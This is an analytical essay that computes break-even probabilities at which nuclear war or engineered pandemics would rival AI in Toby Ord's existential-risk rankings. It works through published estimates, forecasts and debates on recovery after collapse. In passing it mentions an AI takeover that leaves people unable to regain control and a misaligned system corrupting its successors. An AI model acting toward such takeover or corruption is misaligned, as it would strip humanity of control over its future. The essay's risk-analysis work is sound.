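# Break-even conditional probabilities at which nuclear war or engineered pandemics would rival AI as an existential risk

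## The published figures and the break-even calculation

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Published rankings of these risks tend to put artificial intelligence (AI) first, engineered pandemics (outbreaks of pathogens modified or built by people) below it, and nuclear war lower still. In the best-known ranking, published in *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He repeated these figures in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

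Each of those figures combines the probability that the catastrophe happens with the probability that its damage is permanent. A nuclear war could be quite likely this century and still rank far down the list if nearly every such war left a world able to rebuild. The ranking therefore depends on guesses about recovery, because there are no past collapses of a global civilization from which to estimate how often one recovers. A break-even calculation shows how wrong those guesses would have to be to change the order, and with published inputs it takes little more than division.

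### Why a disaster with survivors may not count

Ord divides existential catastrophes into three types by their outcome. In extinction, no humans remain. In an unrecoverable collapse, humans survive without civilization and can't rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives, "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". All three are permanent, but the death toll can range from zero to everyone.

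The word "existential" suggests extinction, and Ord remarked in *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018) that people often mistakenly take "existential risk" to mean only that, even within effective altruism, the movement in which much of this research began. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term, also included any other loss so serious that it must not happen even once, so humanity cannot learn about it by trial and error. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first considers defining existential catastrophe as extinction, then rejects that definition.

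Ord gave the Los Angeles Review of Books an example that the narrow reading misses, in which a large catastrophe destroys civilization and damages the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild. The environmental damage is what makes this catastrophe existential. Without it, the same collapse, with the same number of deaths, would lead to a long dark age from which civilization eventually recovered. That would be a horror of unprecedented scale, but not an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

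Real disasters have also killed many people without being existential catastrophes. Ord estimates that Covid killed more than 25 million people and says it was not an existential risk. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, but Europe still had a future afterwards (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*).

The definition of existential catastrophe can include an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, if they could never take back control. Survivors are therefore weak evidence of recovery after an AI takeover, but much stronger evidence after a war or a plague. This difference may explain much of the gap in Ord's ranking.

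### Ord's figures and what he has said since

Michael Aird (2020), then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, collected most of Ord's estimates in a public database. The rest come from his essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. The last column below divides the AI figure by each of the others and is not Ord's.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 | How many times smaller than AI |
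|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3 |
| Other risks of human origin (nanotechnology, dystopias and so on) | 1 in 50 | 5 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
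| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | |

Ord offers these as orders of magnitude, any of which could easily be out by a factor of 3.

Every break-even value depends on the AI figure, which Ord explained in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and then an 80% chance that humanity would come through the transition still in charge of its future. Multiplying the remaining 20% by 50% gives 10%. This too is a product of two chances, but the first is the chance of an invention, whereas for nuclear war it would be the chance of a disaster. The 20% therefore covers both the catastrophe and its permanence, and is not the probability that an AI catastrophe would be irreversible once it had happened.

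There is also some doubt about what "unaligned AI" includes. Aird lists five possibilities:

- systems that do not even try to do what their operators want;
- systems that try and make catastrophic mistakes;
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- systems that serve what people believe they value, which may differ from what they would value on reflection;
- systems that are not agents at all but do damage as a by-product, for instance by unsettling nuclear strategy.

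Ord's chapter concentrates on the first. It also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse as "other threats", but does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 estimate includes them. If it does not, the total risk from AI is higher than 10%, and the break-even probabilities for nuclear war and pandemics are higher too.

Other estimators have mostly put AI first too, but they disagree widely about the size of its lead. Aird records a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk whose median answers for human extinction by 2100 were 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from the single biggest engineered pandemic and 1% from nuclear wars. AI's risk is 5 times that of nuclear war in the survey, compared with 100 times in Ord's table. James Fodor, replying to Ord in 2020, put AI at 0.05% and extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, a 250-fold gap. A 2015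 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0–10% for AI and ranked nuclear war, at 0.005%, above synthetic biology, at 0.0001%. These estimates are hard to compare because some concern extinction and others any permanent loss, and their end dates differ. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. Even with these caveats, the estimates vary too much for the factors of 3 and 100 in Ord's table to represent a consensus.

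In February 2024, Ord revisited four of the risks but gave no new numbers. The old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and in his view "none of them have moved that far". He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

Ord's reasons on the nuclear side concern both the chance of a war and the chance that a war would lead to existential catastrophe. War became more likely after Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to fighting and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding that work. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026, and Ord expected stockpiles to grow. Larger arsenals could make a war harder to recover from. He had kept his nuclear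 figure low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction.

The good and bad developments on pandemics roughly cancel out. Covid exposed weak institutions, governments spent disappointingly little on biodefence afterwards, and language models may help malicious people make pathogens. But several vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten years, and Ord was hopeful about better air filtration and sequencing methods that can detect an unknown pathogen early. Developments in AI were also mixed. Ord considered it good luck that language models absorb a great deal about human values from their training text and, at that time, did not pursue goals by default. He also welcomed the attention governments had begun to pay to AI, but the largest companies in the world had begun to race one another.

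In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate for AI had gone up or down. He said "I'm not sure" and again weighed the good luck against the racing. That November, in the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative" than when he wrote the book and said that AI posed the most risk at the moment, especially for this decade. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems able to take over the world, was 2038.

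In the transcript of that conversation, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he calls today's gradual form of AI self-improvement "somewhat safer" than the sudden version theorists once imagined. He lists four remaining dangers: capabilities may grow faster than the ability to control them, a misaligned system may corrupt its successors, society may lose the chance to learn from intermediate stages, and the leading laboratory may pull far ahead of the rest. These remarks revise the reasons for his estimate but don't replace the number, so 1 in 10 is still the figure to use in the calculation.

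### The formulas

Let P be the hazard probability: the chance that a named catastrophe, such as a full-scale nuclear war, happens within the period. Let q be the permanent-loss probability: the chance that the catastrophe, once it happens, ends in extinction or in a collapse that is never recovered from. The existential risk from the hazard is then

R = P × q

Aird describes a similar calculation from 2018 by Dave Denkenberger, who works on feeding humanity after global disasters. Denkenberger multiplied an annual probability of nuclear war by the damage such a war would do to humanity's far future, which he estimated from a survey of 31 researchers (seven replied, himself included). His model gives a loss of about 0.29% of far-future potential per year, and Anders Sandberg's adaptation of it gives 0.051%. Compounded over a hundred years at a constant rate, these come to roughly 25% and 5%,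 the first well above Ord's figure for AI and the second below it. The comparison is loose, because Denkenberger's second factor is an average loss that includes partial damage, whereas q covers only complete and permanent loss. Still, the results show that whether nuclear war ranks above AI can depend on this one multiplication.

AI gets the same treatment. Write P(AI) for the chance of an AI catastrophe and f for the AI permanence factor, the chance that such a catastrophe can never be reversed:

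R(AI) = P(AI) × f

To find the break-even value of q, keep P and R(AI) fixed and ask which q makes the two risks equal. Setting P × q* equal to R(AI) and dividing by P gives

q* = R(AI) / P

Ord's table lists only the finished risks, without P or q. It still yields something useful, namely the ratio of the two risks, k = R(AI) / R. Since P does not move, q has to rise by exactly that ratio to produce a tie. Alternatively q can stay where it is and f can fall by the same ratio:

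q* = k × q  and  f* = f / k

For engineered pandemics k is 3, and for nuclear war it is 100.

Some value of f will always bring AI's risk down to the level of the other hazard, but increasing q may not raise the other hazard to AI's level, because q cannot exceed 100%. At that point every occurrence of the catastrophe would be permanent and R would equal P, so a hazard whose P is below R(AI) cannot match AI through q alone. On Ord's figures, any rival to AI needs at least a 10% chance of happening by 2120. q can rise k-fold only if it starts at 1/k or lower, which is 1% for nuclear war and about 33% for engineered pandemics.

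The value of q* also depends on how the hazard is defined. Narrowing "nuclear war" from any exchange of warheads to only an all-out exchange lowers P and raises q. If the excluded smaller wars carried no existential risk, R and k stay the same, but q* rises because P is in its denominator. A break-even q is therefore close to meaningless unless P is reported with it.

For war and disease it helps to open up q. After the catastrophe there are three possibilities. Everyone dies, with probability d. Or civilization collapses and leaves survivors, with probability c. Or civilization comes through damaged but standing. Only a collapse raises the question of recovery, so let n be the non-recovery probability, the chance that a collapsed civilization with survivors never recovers. Then

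q = d + c × n

Put this in place of q in the break-even condition and solve for n:

n* = (R(AI) / P − d) / c

If d alone is larger than R(AI) / P, then n* is negative, and the hazard outranks AI even if every collapse ends in recovery. If n* is above 100%, the hazard ranks below AI even if every collapse is permanent. The hazard's maximum existential risk is now P × (d + c), which is lower than the earlier maximum of P because n only affects outcomes that involve a collapse.

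q excludes Ord's third category, dystopia. A world war could in principle end in permanent tyranny, so a calculation using q somewhat understates the risk from war.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century and an 80% chance of being irreversible. Suppose some other hazard has a 40% chance of happening. When it happens, it kills everyone 1% of the time and brings about a collapse with survivors 50% of the time, and 2% of such collapses are never recovered from. All of these numbers are made up. They give:

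- R(AI) = 10% × 80% = 8%
- q = 1% + 50% × 2% = 2%
- R = 40% × 2% = 0.8%
- k = 8% / 0.8% = 10
- q* = 8% / 40% = 20%
- n* = (20% − 1%) / 50% = 38%
- f* = 80% / 10 = 8%

AI is the larger risk by a factor of ten. For the risks to be equal, q would have to rise from 2% to 20%, or f would have to fall from 80% to 8%. If only the non-recovery probability changes, it has to rise from 2% to 38%, a factor of 19. Direct extinction supplies half of the initial q and stays fixed, so the collapse route has to supply the whole increase. The break-even calculation multiplies the chance that recovery fails, rather than dividing the chance that it succeeds, and the multiplier is usually larger than the ratio of the risks.

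The two risks are also equal, at 4% each, if q rises fivefold to 10% and f halves to 40%.

Now lower the chance that the hazard happens and leave the rest alone.

| P | R | q* | n* | f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8% | 20% | 38% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 80% | 158% | 2% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 160% | 318% | 1% |

At P = 5%, the break-even q is 160%, which is impossible for a probability. Even if every occurrence wiped out humanity's future, the hazard's existential risk would be 5%, below AI's 8%. Matching AI would require a higher P or a lower AI estimate. With P at 5% and q at 100%, f would have to drop from 80% to 50%.

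In the middle row, the q* of 80% is high but possible, yet the hazard could not overtake AI just by becoming harder to recover from. It causes extinction or collapse only 51% of the time, so even if no collapsed civilization ever recovered, q would be 51% and the risk 5.1%. This is why n* is an impossible 158%. To reach 80%, the hazard would also have to become more destructive.

The 38% in the first row is the value of n at which someone who accepts the other inputs should stop ranking AI first. The calculation provides no evidence about how often civilizations recover, so an estimate of n has to come from elsewhere, such as history or studies of what survivors would have left to work with. If that evidence put n between 1% and 5%, this objection would not change the ranking. If it allowed anything from 20% to 60%, AI might or might not rank first.

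Errors in the inputs also change the threshold. Someone who thinks the AI figure should be 4% rather than the invented 8% gets an n* of 18% rather than 38%, and someone who thinks it should be 16% gets 78%. So two people can agree about how hard it is to rebuild a civilization and still disagree about which risk is larger.

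## Nuclear war: the non-recovery probability that would match AI

Ord has published both factors behind his nuclear figure. In the 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he traced his 1 in 1,000 to two guesses: roughly a 5% chance that a full-scale nuclear war happens within a hundred years, and a 2% chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's potential. That makes P 5% and q 2%, and the break-even value of q is

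q* = 10% / 5% = 200%

which no probability can reach. If every full-scale nuclear war ended humanity's future, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 5%, half of Ord's figure for AI. Anyone who accepts his 5% and his 10% has to rank AI first, whatever they believe about rebuilding after a war. To change the order they would have to dispute the chance of war or the AI figure.

A modestly lower estimate for AI would not be enough to make nuclear war match it. Ord said in the same interview that an estimate of 2% for AI would not be all that different from his own 10%, given how much judgment goes into such numbers. With AI at 2%, q* falls to 40%, which is a possible value but still twenty times his estimate of q.

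Ord had expected a higher nuclear figure when he began his research. He settled on a lower one mainly because the scientists now working on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities would cause, don't suggest that it could kill everyone. His remaining 2% mainly allows for things nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, and he worries that some other effect remains undiscovered. He also allows for a future arms race that multiplies arsenals by ten or a hundred, in which case fallout might threaten extinction. Since the 2% doesn't come from a simulation of a war with today's weapons, a better simulation would do little to refute it.

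### Splitting the 2% into extinction and collapse

In a May 2024 comment on Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), Ord said more about the second factor. For nuclear war, supervolcanic eruptions and several other risks, he had assumed that direct extinction and the collapse of civilization contribute about equally. He took collapse to be something like ten times as likely as extinction, but with a 90% chance of recovery.

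Neither statement gives d (extinction) or c (collapse with survivors), but the two together determine both. The result is a reconstruction. Ord has not published these values for nuclear war, and his comment described a whole class of risks four years after the interview. With n at 10% and c at ten times d,

q = d + c × n = d + 10d × 10% = 2d

With q at 2%, d at 1% and c at 10%, one out of every 100 full-scale nuclear wars would kill everyone, and 10 would bring down civilization everywhere but leave survivors. One of those 10 collapses would be permanent. In the other 89 wars, civilization would survive somewhere.

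Now keep d and c fixed and change only the chance that a collapse is permanent.

| Non-recovery probability (n) | q | Existential risk from nuclear war | How many times larger AI's risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01% | 0.05% | 198 |
| 10% (Ord's assumption) | 2% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 100% | 11% | 0.55% | 18 |

The 0.1% and 90% rows reflect views that Ord described to Wiblin and colleagues: some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9%, while others think there is a 90% chance that humanity would not recover. Moving from the first view to the second raises the nuclear risk only tenfold, and the AI risk is still 20 times larger. The break-even value n* is (200% − 1%) / 10%, or 1,990%. Recovery has so little influence because it matters only in the one war in ten that causes a collapse, and Ord gives the war itself only a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

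The value of c may be too high. Ord defines "collapse" as no civilization being left anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago, and he finds it very hard to see how a nuclear war could cause that. New Zealand might lose its supply of microprocessors, but he sees no clear reason why its industrial society would end. In his 2024 talk, Ord added that there was no "solid story" about how a war with current arsenals could permanently end civilization. A 10% chance of collapse must therefore again come largely from unknown effects and future weapons.

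Under a looser definition of collapse, more wars would count. Ord mentions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has been more concerned with a fall to a pre-industrial level. Civilization arose independently more than five times, whereas the industrial revolution happened once, so industry might be harder to regain. If, for illustration, half of all full-scale nuclear wars destroyed industry everywhere and d stayed at 1%, the ceiling would be 5% × 51%, or about 2.6%. That is nearly five times the ceiling under Ord's strict definition, but only about a quarter of his figure for AI.

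A commenter called Arepo, replying to Ord under Todd's post, wanted a stricter test of recovery. Survivors might rebuild, but with depleted resources they would develop more slowly and spend longer in the period when a civilization can destroy itself, and they might never get through it. Ord answered that rebuilding still looked easier and faster to him than building the first time. If Arepo is right about every collapse, the nuclear risk rises by 0.45 percentage points, to the 0.55% in the last row of the table. The risk could rise further if the argument also covered wars that civilization survives in a damaged state, but the total could not exceed 5%.

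### How likely the war would have to be

The same equation can be solved for the chance of war. Dividing AI's 10% by q gives the value of P at which the two risks are equal:

- With Ord's q of 2%, P would have to be 500%, which is impossible.
- With q at 11%, so that no collapsed civilization ever recovers, P would have to be about 91%.
- With q at 100%, so that every war is terminal, P would have to be 10%.

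At a constant yearly rate, Ord's 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war per century is about 0.05% a year. A 10% chance per century is about 0.1% a year, and a 91% chance is about 2.4% a year. Someone who thinks Ord is too optimistic about both war and recovery could also raise both probabilities. Multiplying each by ten, to a 50% chance of war and a 20% chance of non-recovery, would give a 10% risk, the same as for AI.

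### Estimates that put nuclear war near AI

Some older estimates come much closer to Ord's AI figure. Denkenberger's model gives a loss of about 25% of far-future potential per century, and Sandberg's version of it gives about 5%. Aird also records a 2016 estimate by Peter McIntyre of 80,000 Hours as 0.6% to 6%, calculated by multiplying 2–20% by 30%. Aird was unsure whether McIntyre meant the next 100 years or the next 200. If he meant 200, the range per century is roughly 0.3% to 3%.

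Different estimates of the chance of war explain part of the gap between these figures and Ord's. Ord's 5% a century is 0.051% a year, which happens to equal Sandberg's entire annual loss. Ord's chance of war would therefore give Sandberg's result only if every war destroyed the whole future. Because a war can't destroy more than that, Denkenberger's chance of war, which he based on a 2013 analysis by Barrett, must be at least as large as his annual loss of 0.29%. Over a century, that is five times Ord's value.

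The rest of the gap arises because all three estimates measure expected lost value, which includes partial losses. In a hypothetical case, a nuclear war has a 30% chance of happening by 2120. It would never cause extinction or a permanent collapse, but it would make the future 20% worse on average, perhaps because the surviving institutions would be crueller. The expected loss is 6% of the future's value, but the existential risk is zero. Comparing that 6% with a 10% chance of losing everything to AI would count partial losses from war but not from AI.

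Aird's database contains a similar estimate for AI. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI, in a narrow sense of alignment, reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, though he said he had made the number up. Denkenberger puts the reduction from nuclear war well above Christiano's figure for AI, while Sandberg and McIntyre put it below. This comparison is the best published case for ranking nuclear war above AI, and it rests largely on a survey that seven people answered.

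Estimates of extinction or complete loss are much lower. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that the chance of "a civilization-ending nuclear war" in the next century was 0.3% or more, though Aird was unsure whether this meant extinction alone. In 2008 the researcher Alexey Turchin put the chance of extinction from nuclear war or a "doomsday machine" in the 21st century at around 1%. Both estimates are above Ord's 0.1% but well below 10%.

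### Grilo's extinction estimate and Shulman's reply

Ord's 2024 comment surprised Vasco Grilo, who had modeled the risk of extinction from nuclear war himself. Ord's estimate, half of 0.1% per century, is about 5 in a million per year. Grilo's is about 6 in a trillion per year, and he pointed out under Todd's post that Ord's was 843,000 times higher.

Grilo estimated the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war by taking the geometric mean of two estimates. The first is the product of three probabilities: a 1.31% yearly chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war, which he derived from a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus; a 4.22% chance that the resulting war leaves the world unable to produce enough food; and a 1 in a million chance that such a shortage ends in extinction. This comes to about 5.5 in 10 billion per year. The second estimate, which he derived from deaths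 in past wars, is roughly 9,000 times smaller. His final figure is far below the median forecasts of nuclear extinction in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants.

The estimate depends mostly on the 1 in a million figure, which Grilo chose because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A critic objected that a species' chances in a global famine could be quite different from its chances in ordinary times. Grilo replied that humans would be in the position of an ordinary mammal species only once food had run short. Another critic argued that when a model produces a number this small, nearly all of the real risk lies in what the model leaves out. That objection seems right, and it is close to Ord's reason for keeping his 2%. Grilo has shown that extinction by the known route is very unlikely, but an estimate of humanity's chance of survival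 should also allow for unknown routes.

The dispute hardly matters for the break-even calculation. If d is zero and the other reconstructed values stay the same, Ord's nuclear risk falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. The ceiling, which assumes no recovery from any collapse, falls from 0.55% to 0.5%.

Grilo also doubts that human extinction in a nuclear war would be a permanent loss, because another intelligent species might evolve. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average after a mass extinction like the one 66 million years ago, and that Earth stays habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. But Ord's definition concerns humanity's potential, so under it a successor species does not undo the loss.

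Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher of existential risk, agrees with Grilo about direct extinction. In a comment on the essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, Shulman (2020) considered extinction very unlikely in a war with current arsenals. He put the chance by 2100 far enough below 0.1% that he judged work on nuclear risk mainly by the deaths and disruption it could prevent.

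His reservation was about larger arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the peak of the Cold War and about 14,000 when he wrote. He put the full cost of an additional intercontinental missile at $50–100 million and American military spending at over $700 billion a year, so one year's budget would buy 7,000 to 14,000 missiles. An arms race could therefore raise q considerably, though P would still limit the total risk.

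In a later reply to Grilo, Shulman said that Ord's estimate of nuclear extinction was too high. But he thought most of the existential risk came from outcomes other than a war killing everyone. A war that wrecked the United States, its allies and Russia could end international cooperation and release hidden stocks of biological weapons. It could also leave a dictatorship dominating the world when powerful AI arrives, and that dictatorship might then make its rule permanent. Grilo answered that there has been little research on how likely such a lock-in is. He would not be surprised if the chance of an AI lock-in caused by nuclear war were below 1 in 100 million this century. He did not derive that figure, and neither man offered much evidence on this question.

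Most of the harm Shulman describes falls outside q, which covers only extinction and unrecovered collapse. The ceiling still applies to that harm because it happens only if there is a war. If the chance of war is 5%, the direct and indirect effects of war can add at most 5 percentage points of existential risk. Only harm from the threat of war, such as rivals cutting corners on safety because they fear each other, could add more than that, and Ord left this harm out of his nuclear figure.

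### Forecasts of nuclear war since 2022

The chance of war therefore limits every argument for ranking nuclear war above AI, and several newer forecasts of it are higher than Ord's.

Forecasters in a 2022 project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, estimated a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year. They considered this similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War, and thought a nuclear escalation was most likely to start through an accident or false alarm.

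Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) a slightly different question, about the probability of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute published their study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, with the Open Nuclear Network. The median expert gave a probability of 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

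More recent numbers are available only second-hand. *Composite model* (2026), a blogger's June 2026 model of great-power war, lists Metaculus forecasts of 35% for a nuclear detonation by 2050 and about 11% for a thermonuclear war by 2070. The Metaculus forecast was 29% in January 2024 on what appears to be the same detonation question.

These forecasts cover different periods, so the table below converts each to a century by assuming a constant yearly rate. It also applies Ord's 5% and the reconstructed values of q. The conversion is crude, especially for 2022, when Russia had just invaded Ukraine and the risk may have been unusually high.

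| Forecast | Chance over a century (P) | q* against AI's 10% | Risk if q is 2% | Risk if no collapse recovers (q = 11%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 1% by 2045 | 4.7% | 214% | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| Ord, 5% by 2120 | 5% | 200% | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear experts, 5% by 2045 | 22% | 46% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Metaculus, 11% by 2070 | 23% | 43% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 2022 project, 0.35% in one year | 30% | 34% | 0.6% | 3.3% |

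The superforecasters' result is almost the same as Ord's. The experts put the chance of war more than four times as high, which makes a tie with AI possible. A tie requires a chance of war, P, of at least 10%, which lies between the estimates of the two groups that Williams and colleagues surveyed. So whether nuclear war could match AI at any non-recovery probability, q, depends on which group is closer to the truth.

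Even with the higher forecasts, pessimism about recovery isn't enough to make nuclear war match AI. AI's risk is still at least three times as large in the last column, where no collapsed civilization ever recovers. For the risks to be equal, a far larger share of large nuclear wars would have to end in collapse. With the experts' 22% and d at 1%, if 60% of these wars brought down civilization everywhere, six times the reconstructed value, the break-even n* would be (46% − 1%) / 60%, or 75%. Three out of four such collapses would then have to be permanent.

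The experts' row also overstates the risk from nuclear war somewhat, because the event they forecast is broader than Ord's. Ten million deaths is about one person in 800, and a regional war could kill that many without threatening civilization elsewhere. If many of the wars the experts had in mind are regional, the average q for the group is lower than for full-scale wars, and the 0.4% in the table is too high. The problem is clearer with the Metaculus forecast for a single detonation. Extrapolating its 35% by 2050 to a century gives more than 80%, which lowers q* to about 12%. Even that seems out of reach, because the event could be one warhead used against one military target.

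Good forecasters may also disagree about the chance of war by much more than a factor of five. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, reported that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million. That question is much narrower than the chance of a world war within a century, and Carnegie knew of no systematic test of whether forecasts of nuclear use usually vary this much.

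## Engineered pandemics: why a factor of three closes the gap

Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, a third of his 1 in 10 for AI. The two risks would therefore be equal if q, the chance that such a pandemic does permanent damage once it happens, were three times as high. A factor of three is within the error Ord allows for in any single estimate. For nuclear war, the corresponding probability would have to be a hundred times as high, which is impossible because the chance of war is too low.

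Ord split his nuclear and AI figures into two factors each in a conversation with Wiblin and colleagues. He gave reasons for his pandemic figure of 1 in 30 but did not split it, so P and q have to be assumed. The table lists several values for P, the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2120, and gives for each the q that would produce Ord's figure and the q that would produce a tie with AI.

| Assumed P | q implied by 1 in 30 | Break-even q |
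|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 200% (impossible) |
| 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 50% | 7% | 20% |

If P is below 10%, engineered pandemics can't match AI's existential risk at any value of q. If P is 20%, one engineered pandemic in six would have to cause an existential catastrophe for Ord's figure to hold, and one in two for the risk to equal AI's.

The rows differ partly in what they count as an engineered pandemic, and the definition can change q a lot. Ord said in his 2024 talk that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid had escaped from a laboratory. If it did, pandemics that start in research are not especially rare, and their q is probably far below 7%. The 1 in 30 has to come from much worse pandemics.

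Ord's figures also include the effect of future efforts to reduce the risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, the total risk this century would be about 1 in 3, twice his published 1 in 6. He expects near misses involving AI and engineered pathogens to prompt a response. Suppose, for illustration, that this response halves both risks, from 20% to 10% for AI and from 6.7% to 3.3% for engineered pandemics. If it succeeded for AI but failed for pandemics, the risks would be 10% and 6.7%, and the AI risk would be 1.5 times the pandemic risk instead of 3 times.

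### If half the risk is extinction and half is collapse

For nuclear war, Ord assumed equal contributions from extinction and collapse, with a 90% chance of recovery. He did not name pandemics, so applying the assumption to them shows what would follow from it but does not reconstruct his view.

Half of 1 in 30 is 1.67%, which is then the chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone by 2120. The other 1.67% comes from collapses that are never reversed. If one collapse in ten is permanent, the chance of a collapse is 16.7%. These chances cover the whole period and already include P, so the break-even value of n, the non-recovery probability, is the same whatever P is:

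1.67% + 16.7% × n* = 10%, so n* = 50%

| Non-recovery probability (n) | Existential risk from engineered pandemics | AI's risk divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| 10% (Ord's assumption) | 3.3% | 3 |
| 50% | 10% | 1 |
| 90% | 16.7% | 0.6 |
| 100% | 18.3% | 0.55 |

Raising the chance that civilization never recovers from a collapse from near zero to 90% moves engineered pandemics above AI, although the same change left nuclear war far below it. Someone who thinks a collapsed civilization has less than an even chance of recovering, and who accepts the other inputs, should rank engineered pandemics above AI. The ceiling of 18.3% is also higher than Ord's estimate of total existential risk.

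The threshold depends heavily on the equal split. The next table keeps the total at 1 in 30 and n at 10%, and changes only the share of the risk that comes from direct extinction.

| Share from extinction | Chance of extinction | Chance of collapse | Break-even n | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 30% | 33.3% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 25% | 37% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 50% | 18.3% |
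| 75% | 2.5% | 8.3% | 90% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 3.3% | 210% (impossible) | 6.3% |

If extinction accounts for more than about 78% of the risk, pessimism about recovery cannot change the ranking, because too little of the risk comes from collapse.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the balance between extinction and collapse depends on the risk. The fossil record suggests that disease very rarely wipes out a species like ours, so he wrote in *The Precipice* that most of the remaining risk from natural pandemics would come from civilization collapsing and failing to re-establish itself. For engineered pandemics, he worries mainly that someone may try to kill everyone, which suggests that extinction makes up a larger share of the risk.

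One piece of second-hand evidence points the other way. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote, in a post asking how likely an irrecoverable collapse would be if 90% of people died, that Ord had raised this possibility in a private discussion to explain his high figure for biological risk. If that is accurate, the lower shares of extinction in the table are closer to his thinking, and n matters even more. But this is a passing remark with no numbers.

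The equal split also requires a 1 in 6 chance that a pandemic destroys civilization everywhere by 2120, under Ord's strict definition of collapse. That seems hard to reconcile with his reading of history. He pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that the Black Death did not cause even a regional collapse. European diseases may have killed up to 90% of people in the Americas, though it is hard to separate those deaths from the ones caused by war and conquest. Anyone who finds 1 in 6 too high has to lower the total risk or attribute more of it to extinction. Either change makes AI's lead less sensitive to n.

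### Whether 1 in 30 is too high

Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. He attributes the difference to intent. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and it favours killing the host only when that helps them spread, whereas people who build a weapon may want to kill as many people as possible.

Ord described three sources of engineered pandemics to Wiblin and colleagues. The first is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. He expected little of the risk to come from this research because the results are only somewhat worse than the wild forms, although in 2024 he called it one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had concerned him most. The second is state weapons programmes. The third, and the largest over the century, is small groups who want to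 kill everyone. Such groups are weak today, but Ord expects biotechnology to spread. He thought it took about a year before students could repeat leading scientists' work with the gene-editing method CRISPR and with gene drives, which push a genetic change through a wild population. As the number of capable people grows by a factor of thousands or millions, so does the chance that one of them has this very rare motive.

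The argument gives a good reason to rate engineered pandemics well above natural ones. It does not show that anyone could make a pathogen able to end humanity's future, and Ord was reluctant to discuss that question in public. When asked how much he had held back in the book about the worst cases, he answered "Quite a lot." *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers of a large 2022 forecasting tournament had the same worry about spreading dangerous ideas, so they asked participants for extinction forecasts on pathogens without written reasons. This caution is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the most important step in the argument. Ord conceded that people shouldn't simply trust someone who says they have heard something frightening.

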